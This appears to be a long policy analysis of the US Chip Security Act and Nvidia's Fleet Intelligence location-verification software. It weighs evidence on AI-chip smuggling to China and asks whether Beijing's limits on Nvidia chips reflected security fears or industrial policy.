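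It is less clear whether the software can show which country a chip is in. Nvidia's December announcement mentioned only that customers could group their machines by physical or cloud location, and the developer post added nothing about checking the country. If customers supply the location themselves, a smuggler could register a server in Shenzhen as one in Johor. But an Nvidia official had told Reuters that the software would use a form of ping check, estimating location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as well as other internet services can. In November 2026 Nvidia described the tool as one that lets customers verify "the identity and location of their products" for audits by BIS. In neither announcement has Nvidia given an error rate or explained how the check would hold up against a customer who wanted to cheat.

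To distinguish the product from a kill switch, Nvidia said that its servers receive data but cannot write anything back to the chip, and that no feature of its GPUs allows a remote party to disable them. It also made the agent open-source, so that customers can read the code or inspect a sample of the output before sending any. These are real safeguards against remote control, but they do less to keep a chip's location private, because a server can time a reply without any special code at the customer's end, and customers cannot learn from the agent's code what Nvidia infers from the timing. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* called it "up for debate" whether such a capability would count as a backdoor, and predicted that the Chinese government would be displeased.

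On 30 November 2026, after about a year of offering Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool, Nvidia announced that it would require it for "neocloud" providers (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool then covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a modest number for a company that runs several hundred thousand in its own cloud. Nvidia also promised to continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer. The announcement came one day before Jensen Huang was due to face questions in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, relays Bloomberg's assessment that the overhaul was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

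The software is now a condition of doing business for these customers. Nvidia still has no kill switch, but these customers have to let it see where their chips are. The requirement applies to foreign cloud companies but not to American ones, which makes sense if the aim is to stop chips from leaking abroad. It could also confirm a foreign buyer's suspicions about whose interests the software serves.

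### "Potentially infeasible"

While Nvidia was preparing this product for general release, its trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), was arguing that Congress should not require anything of the kind. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, issued on 3 March 2026, SIA president John Neuffer said that the association's members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Like Reber, he warned that rushing such features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

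In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, however, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could technically carry out the bill's location requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but when the subject came up their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests to comment or confirm his description.

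This is one man's recollection of unrecorded conversations, and he co-sponsored the bill. His account is still easy to believe, because Nvidia had confirmed eleven months earlier that it had roughly this kind of software, and less than three weeks after the interview it made that software compulsory for some customers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", but doesn't say when or where Nvidia said this.

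If Foster's account is accurate, it contradicts the association's statement more than Nvidia's. The association speaks for many chipmakers, some of which may be less well prepared, and Neuffer was objecting to on-chip mechanisms under a blanket rule. Even so, "infeasible" is hard to defend for Nvidia's newest products. It is even harder to defend because the bill would not require pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that facility inspections or company attestations would also satisfy the draft.

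The stronger half of the objection is that the checks are "untested." A system that works for customers who want to monitor their own machines has not been tested against an owner who deletes the agent, keeps the chips offline or forges the replies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this kind of complaint a catch-22, since the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. The group has a point about full-scale deployment, but that does not rule out first testing the checks on a few thousand chips against people determined to cheat.

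A narrower form of Reber's position still holds. He denied that Nvidia's chips contain kill switches, and nothing in Foster's account or in Fleet Intelligence suggests that they do. He never claimed that location checks were impossible. But for one class of customer, Nvidia has given up the principle that such software is acceptable because the user chooses it. It did so through its own terms of business, not under a statute. When Nvidia offered to work with Congress against smuggling, it did not endorse the Chip Security Act.

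Nvidia's argument against kill switches may soon matter more than it did in 2025. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate and pass a check before connecting. Those requirements are much closer to the kill switch Nvidia objects to.

### What Nvidia stands to gain or lose

Nvidia has a financial interest in opposing kill switches and tracking mandates. China accounted for 13% of its sales in the fiscal year before the dispute, and Chinese customers who believe the chips are under American control may buy elsewhere. The same fear could spread to buyers in other countries. This interest is a reason to check Nvidia's argument but not to dismiss it, because a vendor that talks to foreign customers every day may well know what would put them off.

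Nvidia also has a financial interest in resisting location checks, because it earns money when it sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses his remark to explain the industry's resistance. Sacks was giving an opinion about companies in general, which proves nothing about Nvidia's conduct. But a reliable location check would expose sales that Nvidia has no financial reason to look for, and might oblige the company to report them.

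Huang's public statements about chip smuggling have changed considerably. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported that in May 2025 he told journalists there was "no evidence" of Nvidia's AI chips being smuggled to China. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee under oath, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) adds that he maintained Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

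The admission removes the easiest objection to location checks, that they had no problem to solve. It also suggests a commercial reason why Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory when it did. A company that runs its own checks can choose the method, decide which customers to exempt and control the servers. Under a statute, Congress and the Commerce Department would make at least some of those decisions.

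## The case for the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (S.1705) on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a nearly identical House bill, H.R. 3447, with Foster as its leading Democrat. The House bill's original sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats, according to the list published by FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that endorses the bill.

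Supporters argue first that the US government can see little of where exported chips end up. BIS approves exports based on documents about the buyer and the destination, and a competent smuggler can supply convincing documents. In a ping check, the chip itself responds, using a key that someone who forges shipping papers doesn't have. The location need not be precise. Tim Fist told Reuters that knowing only the country would let BIS separate chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those worth investigating.

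Supporters argue that the location check is not a backdoor, because it gives nobody power over the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes software that would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and do nothing else. The chip would keep working normally even if its owner had moved it to a forbidden country. The group says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

Finally, supporters argue that location checks would make American chips easier to buy abroad, the opposite of what Nvidia predicts. A government that cannot tell an honest buyer in Malaysia from a smuggler can either restrict sales to the whole region, which pushes honest buyers towards Chinese suppliers, or allow sales freely and accept that some chips will be smuggled. With proof of location, Washington could approve larger shipments to buyers who had shown that earlier ones stayed put.

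Foreign customers would give up some privacy in return for better access to US chips. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious the smuggling is, since heavy smuggling makes cruder controls more likely, and on what the bill commits Washington to. The bill's wording changed substantially between May 2025 and June 2026.

### The evidence of smuggling

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are large and uncertain. The Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, for 2024. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 article in CSET's newsletter, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 over 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The two estimates may rest on different methods, but if they are comparable, smuggling more than doubled in 2025.

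The criminal cases are more concrete, though they remain allegations until a court decides them. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, on charges of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A House committee approved the bill a week later, and Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given it new urgency. If the charge is true, the diversion began with a founder of a supplier, which is a reason to doubt any system that relies on sellers' assurances.

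The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. The case illustrates the supporters' point about paperwork, because an inspector who reads labels might pass a dummy server, even though it has no chip to sign a cryptographic challenge.

The same article mentions a plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million, which the Justice Department announced on 25 March. That is about $283,000 a chip, compared with $36,000–50,000 in the Action Fund's estimate for 2024. The 600 items may have been servers containing several chips each, in which case the number of chips was much higher.

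Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. Jensen Huang conceded the point to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 and blamed the length of the supply chain. The chips reach China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," he said, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips. His prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government must work together.

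That is close to the supporters' own view of the problem, although Huang did not endorse their bill. His testimony also doesn't show how large the problem is. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) says Huang was evasive about how many chips went to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of the hearing.

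McGuire, relying partly on reporting by the *New York Times*, describes how little the existing rules required of Megaspeed. In late 2023 Washington blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly formed Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider within four days. Megaspeed ended the year with only $5.7 million in cash, but it secured a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Its suppliers needed no licence because on paper the company was Singaporean.

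Huang told the senators that chips often sit in boxes at a data centre for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and that Nvidia had tried to inspect Megaspeed's chips. AP reports that Nvidia came to suspect Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, reportedly in June 2025, but McGuire writes that other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. The Justice Department is investigating.

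Supporters can fairly say that the Megaspeed case shows the limits of voluntary inspection, but it is a weaker argument for pings in particular. Chips in boxes cannot respond to a ping, though months without a response from expensive new hardware would have been a warning. A ping also would not have shown who really controlled the company. If a Chinese customer rented the chips over the internet while they stayed in Southeast Asia, the chips would have passed every location check. The BIS rule of November 2026 separately prohibits Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy.

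### The bill as introduced

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that every controlled AI chip carry "mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. Licence holders would have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

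The next stage was more open-ended. Commerce had a year to study what further mechanisms to add, then two years to require any it judged appropriate. The study had to cover "workload verification methods", which are ways to check what a chip is computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The permitted aims included any national security or foreign policy objective that the Commerce Secretary considered appropriate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) was almost the same, except that the Senate bill gave the Secretary of Defense a role in the studies.

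Neither bill had a clause about kill switches. A draft replacement of 15 July 2025 with the same title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had one, but the introduced texts were still official when the CAC summoned Nvidia two weeks later. Chinese state media were wrong that the bill would force companies to install backdoors. They had better reason to suspect that Congress was interested in more than location, since the bill required the government to study ways of altering chips after sale and set almost no limit on the purpose.

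### What the House committee approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten H.R. 3447 on 26 March 2026 by a recorded vote of 42–0, according to the official action line reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* and to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote that day, but it may have been describing an earlier step in the meeting.

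*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee version's main provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman is a blogger who says they have no legal experience, but the quotations are verbatim. In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding a further revision to the House's annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

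| | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | The same, so far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations to Congress |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
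| Reports to BIS | Licence holders must report credible information of diversion or tampering | Commerce's rule must require a report whenever a check fails to rule out diversion | Commerce's rule may require such reports |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms themselves | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

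Rehman attributes the longer deadlines to industry pressure, which is plausible but unproven. In the worst case, stronger mechanisms would become mandatory about four years after enactment.

For buyers, the most important change is that a chip no longer has to report its location. The June text allows compliance through periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site, periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, pings through a trusted landmark server, or another method that Commerce finds reliable. The Action Fund points out that inspections and attestations would suit air-gapped data centres, which have no outside network connection. They would also suit customers who object to American software on their machines but will let an inspector in.

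The later versions of the bill also narrow what the check has to prove. The 2025 bills were concerned with whether a chip was at the place named in its licence. The later versions are concerned with whether it has gone illegally to a destination of concern, which the June text defines as a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce adds. A data centre in Singapore would need to show only that its chips are not in China, which a single nearby landmark server can often establish.

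Not every company could use every method, however. Only companies headquartered in the United States, their subsidiaries, and other entities that Commerce considers reliable may attest. Commerce can also vary the mechanisms by region and by party. An American cloud company in Johor might sign a statement, while a Malaysian competitor there would have to accept pings or inspectors. The June text exempts chips inside the United States. These rules make sense for catching smugglers, who operate abroad, but they would put the heaviest burden on the foreign-owned companies most inclined to suspect American motives.

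The June text also has no exception for chips lawfully sold to China. Read literally, it would require a security mechanism even on an H200 licensed for a customer in Shenzhen, which could hardly be smuggled into China because it would already be there legally. Commerce could presumably satisfy the law with an audit, but a Chinese regulator would have reason to ask which method Commerce had chosen.

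Rehman's sharpest criticism is that the inspections are only "periodic". If the operator knows when auditors are coming, it can move or borrow chips beforehand, and Rehman notes that nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. The alleged dummy servers suggest that this is a real risk. The options that foreign customers would find least intrusive may also be the easiest to cheat.

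### What Washington would learn

The 2025 bills required a report only when an exporter had credible information that something was wrong. The committee version requires one whenever a check fails to confirm that the chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify the result or repair the mechanism. This would have covered chips that sat in boxes and sent no signal. It would also cover an honest operator who could not fix a slow connection in time. Huizenga's June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require such reports.

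The Action Fund says companies would keep the location data unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That describes the 2025 reporting duty better than the committee's, and it omits the government's own powers. The 2025 bills and the June amendment all let Commerce verify the location and ownership of an exported chip "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". They also let Commerce keep a register of every such chip, with its location and current user, and demand the information needed to maintain it.

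The register is optional, but Rehman wants it to be compulsory because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. A ministry that considers the location of its computing power sensitive would find the register alarming, even if pings could not reveal what the chips were computing.

### What the kill-switch clause rules out

The Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the clause it relies on is weaker. Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means limiting or stopping a chip outside an approved area. The same clause covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and another excludes location checks that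 need physical changes to the hardware.

This clause is a rule about how to read the Act. It prevents Commerce from demanding a kill switch and claiming that Congress ordered it. A chipmaker could use it to resist such a demand. The clause also shows that the sponsors wanted location checks without remote control, unlike the operating licences CNAS proposed.

But the clause states only that the Act does not direct a shutdown function; it does not prohibit manufacturers from building one. A companion provision preserves all the other enforcement powers that Commerce and other agencies have under export-control law, so if existing law already allows BIS to make such a function a condition of an export licence, BIS keeps that power. Commerce could arguably even choose, on its own initiative, to require one as an "enhanced" mechanism in the second stage, though a court might well reject that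 reading because it would leave the clause with very little effect.

The second-stage study in the June text no longer mentions workload verification, methods of modifying chips, or the catch-all purpose of serving any foreign-policy objective. Commerce would still have to examine any other method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", a phrase broad enough to include an operating licence. If the sponsors want to reassure foreign buyers, they could replace the rule of construction with a plain sentence forbidding Commerce to require a kill switch, although Congress could override it with a later law.

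### Foster's operating licences

Foster has openly said he wants such a law. The House bill he co-sponsored in May 2025 included the tracking he had described to Reuters ten days earlier, but not his proposal to stop unlicensed chips from booting. The study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips may have been a remnant of that proposal, and by June 2026 the study was gone too.

The idea returned in the stricter bill that Foster promised in November 2026, which would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. The Chip Security Act would not authorise this, but it would create a government office with experience of chip security rules and possibly a register of chips. If companies chose pings, it would also create a working channel between chips and outside servers. A licensing system could use all three.

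Foster argues that the danger justifies the intrusion. He told Reuters that smuggling is "not an imaginary future problem," and he expects it will eventually emerge that the Chinese military has been designing weapons on large arrays of chips. A mandatory licence would also deny smugglers the use of chips that nobody could recover, which a location check cannot do. But a customer deciding in 2027 whether to accept location software has to consider what the software's American advocates may ask for in 2028. The sponsors are right that the Act contains no kill switch, but one of its leading sponsors is already working on something close to one.

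### Feasibility, cost and value

Some of the firms most confident about location checks also sell them. GeoComply, which co-wrote a paper on using the technology for export controls, could gain business from a mandate. In September 2026, CSET, an academic group, reached a conclusion with more caveats.

CSET compared the available methods on four criteria: whether an outsider can verify the result, and how accurate, resistant to attack and easy to repeat the method is. It found pings and physical inspections the most feasible, ahead of inventory software, video inspections and having owners post chips to an inspector. Inspections become expensive as the number of chips grows, so CSET favours a central ping system, with inspectors following up the leads.

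CSET judges the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. It also finds "significant shortcomings" that limit the checks' net value, and thinks these have received too little attention. These findings support the claim that the technology can help, but not the Action Fund's claim that China would lose "its smuggling pipeline", because some smugglers will accept the added expense and risk of extracting keys, delaying replies or keeping chips offline.

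CSET recommends that companies start with the location-verification method they prefer, so that industry can test the options before BIS decides whether to mandate one. The bill would allow this by offering a choice of mechanisms. CSET also wants a single entity to know where each chip is supposed to be and to report when it is elsewhere, even after several resales. The 2025 bills put this duty on licence holders, who may lose track of a chip once they sell it. The June text leaves Commerce to clarify who is responsible. If Huang is right that the leaks happen among his customers' customers' customers, who is responsible could matter more than how accurately chips are located.

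The Act would cost the government little. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an estimate by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), puts the cost at $12 million over 2026–2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten extra full-time staff at BIS. CBO also expects businesses to spend less than $214 million a year on supplying information to the government, which is the threshold at which a federal mandate on business counts as expensive. That amount excludes the security mechanisms themselves, because exporters of controlled chips already need a licence, to which they have no automatic right, and federal law does not treat new licence conditions as mandates. The estimate is therefore little guide to what Nvidia or its customers would pay.

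### Would proof of location bring more exports?

The promise of larger exports is the part of the supporters' case most likely to appeal to a foreign government, but the bill does little to guarantee it. The 2025 texts expressed Congress's view that security mechanisms "may" lead to larger and faster shipments. The June text requires Commerce to send Congress any recommendations for relaxing controls on countries whose chips carry the mechanisms, but it does not require anyone to relax them. A buyer would therefore have to accept the mechanisms without knowing whether larger exports would follow.

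CBO expects the bill to lead the government to deny more export licences, though it gives no figure and expects very few additional people to face penalties. This forecast fits poorly with supporters' argument that the bill would help sell more chips. Denials could rise at first, while exporters adapt, and fall once buyers had built a record of compliance, but neither CBO nor the Action Fund offers evidence on whether this would happen.

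Supporters of the Act can draw a better argument from recent events than from its text. In November 2026, BIS imposed licence requirements on five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, where Megaspeed had operated. The Action Fund had warned that broad restrictions of this kind would follow if Washington could not distinguish honest buyers from smugglers. A Malaysian data-centre company now needs a licence because of what other companies may have done. It might well prefer a reliable check if that would remove the licence requirement, whatever it thought of American intentions. Washington could make the offer credible by announcing in advance which controls it would lift for compliant buyers.

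The sponsors allowed for the possibility that buyers might turn elsewhere. Under the June text, Commerce must assess each year how foreign AI chips compare with American ones. It can waive the Act's requirements only if the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and other export-control powers have failed to deal with the foreign competition. Congress must also receive a quantitative justification 30 days before any waiver. The customers concerned would probably have signed contracts with other suppliers by the time officials had assembled this proof.

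### Progress in the annual defence bill

The sponsors have tried to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress approves almost every year. Huizenga prepared the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) for the previous year's bill and tried again in June 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Senator Banks's office carried on his website, cited several unnamed sources for the plan to include the Act in a package of changes to the Senate version. The package was also to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. A later letter publicised by American Compass, a conservative think tank, urged negotiators to keep all three in the final bill.

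The Chip Security Act was still not law when Huang testified on 3 December 2026. AP reported that day that the bill had bipartisan support and that Congress was still considering new export controls. Two days later McGuire wrote that Congress was likely to pass three measures strengthening those controls by the end of the year, presumably including this one. If the June wording became law in December 2026, Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms to Congress by about July 2027 and issue its final rule by December 2027. Until then, foreign customers would not know whether Commerce would require a signed statement, an inspector's visit or a response transmitted by the chip.

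## Was the Chinese objection about security or industrial policy?

China may not have been reacting to the feature itself, though Nvidia and the Chip Security Act's sponsors both assume that foreign buyers are. Removing the feature, or proving that the H20 lacked it, should have restored sales if the CAC sincerely feared tracking and remote shutdown, but would not have if the summons was a bargaining move or a way to help Chinese chipmakers.

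The two explanations lead to different expectations about how Chinese officials would behave.

| | If officials mainly feared tracking and shutdown | If officials mainly wanted leverage or a market for Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Restrictions tighten when Washington moves closer to a mandate | Restrictions follow trade talks and the progress of Chinese chips |
| Chips | All American AI chips with closed firmware | The chips that Chinese makers can replace |
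| Users | Government bodies and critical infrastructure first | Big commercial buyers too, because their orders are the largest |
| When Chinese chips are scarce | Restrictions hold, or ease only where a shutdown would do little harm | Restrictions ease until supply improves |

Leverage and industrial support are also different motives. A government that wants leverage will relax its restrictions once it gets something in return, but one that wants to build up an industry will keep them until the industry can manage without them.

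### The H20 in the summer of 2025

In early 2025 Chinese companies were buying large quantities of Nvidia's H20 chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told the Commerce Department in a letter of 11 April that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed orders worth about $16 billion (ARI 2025). That was nearly as much as Nvidia's total revenue from China in the previous fiscal year. The CNAS proposals for operating licences had been public for fifteen months by then and had evidently not deterred these companies.

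The US government stopped the trade on 9 April, when it told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and supply contracts it could no longer use.

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were quietly discouraging purchases of the H20 to help domestic chipmakers, ten months before the CAC publicly raised the subject of backdoors. This timing weakens the view that fear of tracking started the restrictions.

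Washington reversed its decision in mid-July 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained why on CNBC. Rabello (2025) reported in *Lutnick* that the aim was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Lutnick added that China was getting only America's "fourth best" chip. Quartz quotes him as saying that China was "more than capable of building their own", so the United States had to stay one step ahead of what the Chinese could build. Talk of addiction is especially offensive in China, where schoolchildren learn that Britain went to war in the nineteenth century to protect its opium trade.

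Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, citing the Financial Times, says officials found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and three bodies stepped up their efforts to move companies to domestic chips. One was the CAC, and the other two were the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither of those two is mainly a security body. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* says China had been moving away from foreign chips for several years, so Lutnick's remarks may have sped up the policy but did not create it.

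TechRadar dates the start of this advice to late July. If that is right, officials were telling companies to stop ordering the H20 at about the time the CAC summoned Nvidia, before they could have studied its answer. A cautious regulator might do the same with a suspect product, but would normally confirm the fault or lift the advice afterwards. The CAC is not known to have done either.

The timing of the summons fits both explanations. It came eight days after the AI Action Plan recommended using location features and, as Chen (2025) pointed out in *For Nvidia*, days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm. The Chip Security Act was almost three months old by then, but Nvidia could not sell the H20 to China for most of that time, so the CAC had little reason to act sooner.

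Chen, advising clients of the consultancy The Asia Group, read the summons as a political signal to a Chinese audience and a reminder to Washington that China could restrict access to its market. He also reported that sources close to the CAC described a real worry that the United States might one day disable Nvidia chips remotely. He noted that Nvidia had just ordered 300,000 H20 chips from its manufacturer, TSMC, and expected sales to stay strong despite the summons, but that forecast was badly wrong.

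### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's filings and earnings statements show two separate blows, the first from Washington and the second largely from Beijing.

| Period | Revenue from China, including Hong Kong | Sales of the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion, or 13% of the total | On sale throughout |
| Quarter to 27 April 2025 | $5.5 billion | $4.6 billion before the US licence requirement |
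| Quarter to 27 July 2025 | $2.8 billion | None to customers in China |
| Quarter to 26 October 2025 | $3.0 billion | About $50 million |

Revenue had halved by 27 July, four days before the summons, so Chinese complaints about backdoors cannot explain the fall. The Chinese guidance may explain why sales did not recover. In August 2025 Nvidia told investors it could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased, but it sold about $50 million. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said large orders had not materialised because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

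The $2–5 billion shortfall is therefore a rough upper limit on what the Chinese objections cost Nvidia that quarter. Fear of tracking must account for only part of it, because the shortfall also includes orders lost because of Lutnick's remarks, support for Chinese chipmakers, and uncertainty over the 15% payment that Washington wanted.

Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that he has since described the share as effectively nothing. He blames the whole fall on American export restrictions. That explanation suits Nvidia, which is lobbying against those restrictions, and it omits China's own restrictions.

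### Later restrictions on other chips

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer and weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. The reason it reported was the performance of Chinese chips, not backdoors. Officials had asked Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers how their products compared with Nvidia's, and had concluded that they now matched or beat the Nvidia chips Washington allowed into China.

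That conclusion was generous. Two months earlier, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) had said that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, especially in memory. The committee's chairman was arguing against the sale, however, and had reason to stress the chip's strength. Whoever was right, officials concerned mainly about remote shutdown would not have needed to compare speeds.

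The order probably cost Nvidia less than the headlines suggested. Chinese companies had been reluctant to buy the chip because it was expensive for what it could do, according to the Korean news report *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026).

The restriction that best fits the security explanation came in November 2025. Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. A government worried about sabotage would sensibly start with data centres it had helped fund and cover every American supplier, as this rule did.

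The treatment of half-built projects is harder to explain on security grounds. If the chips could fail on command, the ones running in finished data centres would be the most dangerous, yet the rule was strictest where chips were easiest to replace. Cost may be the reason, since replacing working equipment is expensive even if the motive is security. State funding is very common in Chinese data centres, so the rule gave Huawei and its competitors a large guaranteed market.

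### The H200 and the shortage of 2026

Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and in January 2026 BIS issued a rule to consider applications individually. By May it had approved ten Chinese companies. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000 chips, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that each had received only about 10,000. Beijing wanted the two companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to support Chinese chipmakers.

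The buyers could put the H200 chips in Hong Kong, but the city lacks the data centres and perhaps the electricity for so many, according to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. The article also reports that purchases needed approval from the NDRC, China's planning agency, so the agency controlled at least part of the process.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Officials had told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors first for inference.

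On its own, the distinction between training and inference is weak evidence for either motive. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so an industrial planner would allow foreign chips for training and reserve inference for domestic suppliers. But a security official might draw the same line. Shutting down chips during a training run would waste a company's time and money, while shutting down the chips that run finished models could interrupt services for millions of people.

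Nvidia had to ship its H200 chips to China through the United States so that Washington could collect its 25% payment. This would have given American agencies an opportunity to tamper with them. A regulator worried about hidden trackers should therefore have found the H200 more alarming than the H20, which did not take that route. But the reported reasons for Beijing's limits on the H200 were concern about dependence on American technology and a desire to support Chinese chipmakers.

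AsiaOne reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November, Nvidia announced a halt to H200 sales there without explaining why. Chinese import limits are an obvious possible cause, but Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Washington had issued new export rules the day before. The halt can't count as evidence of Chinese distrust until its cause is known.

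### A similar chip, treated differently

The clearest test is the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful card for professional workstations that Nvidia can sell to China under the export rules. According to Kwon, it performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which the CAC reportedly told companies to abandon in September 2025.

A year later the official attitude had changed. AsiaOne's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) relays a report by the American technology publication The Information that the industry ministry had asked companies how many RTX PRO 5500s they planned to buy and told some that it intended to approve the purchases. Reuters could not verify this, but the orders that followed make it believable. In October, BNN Bloomberg reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards at about $11,400 each, and that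 orders from all Chinese customers exceeded six million.

Buyers mainly want the cards for inference, and officials were apparently ready to allow millions of them for that use. This weakens the idea that officials were keeping American chips away from live services.

No new evidence had emerged in the meantime that Nvidia was more trustworthy. The card comes from the same company and depends on the same closed software. The threat of tracking requirements from Washington had grown, since the Chip Security Act had passed a House committee. If fear of tracking had been driving Chinese policy, officials should have become stricter.

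Chip supply, however, had become much tighter. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. Kwon adds that the price of the discontinued 6000D had doubled, and that Chinese manufacturers were struggling to catch up because they could not get the most advanced chipmaking equipment. The easing of restrictions fits the prediction that they depend on whether Chinese companies can make enough chips themselves.

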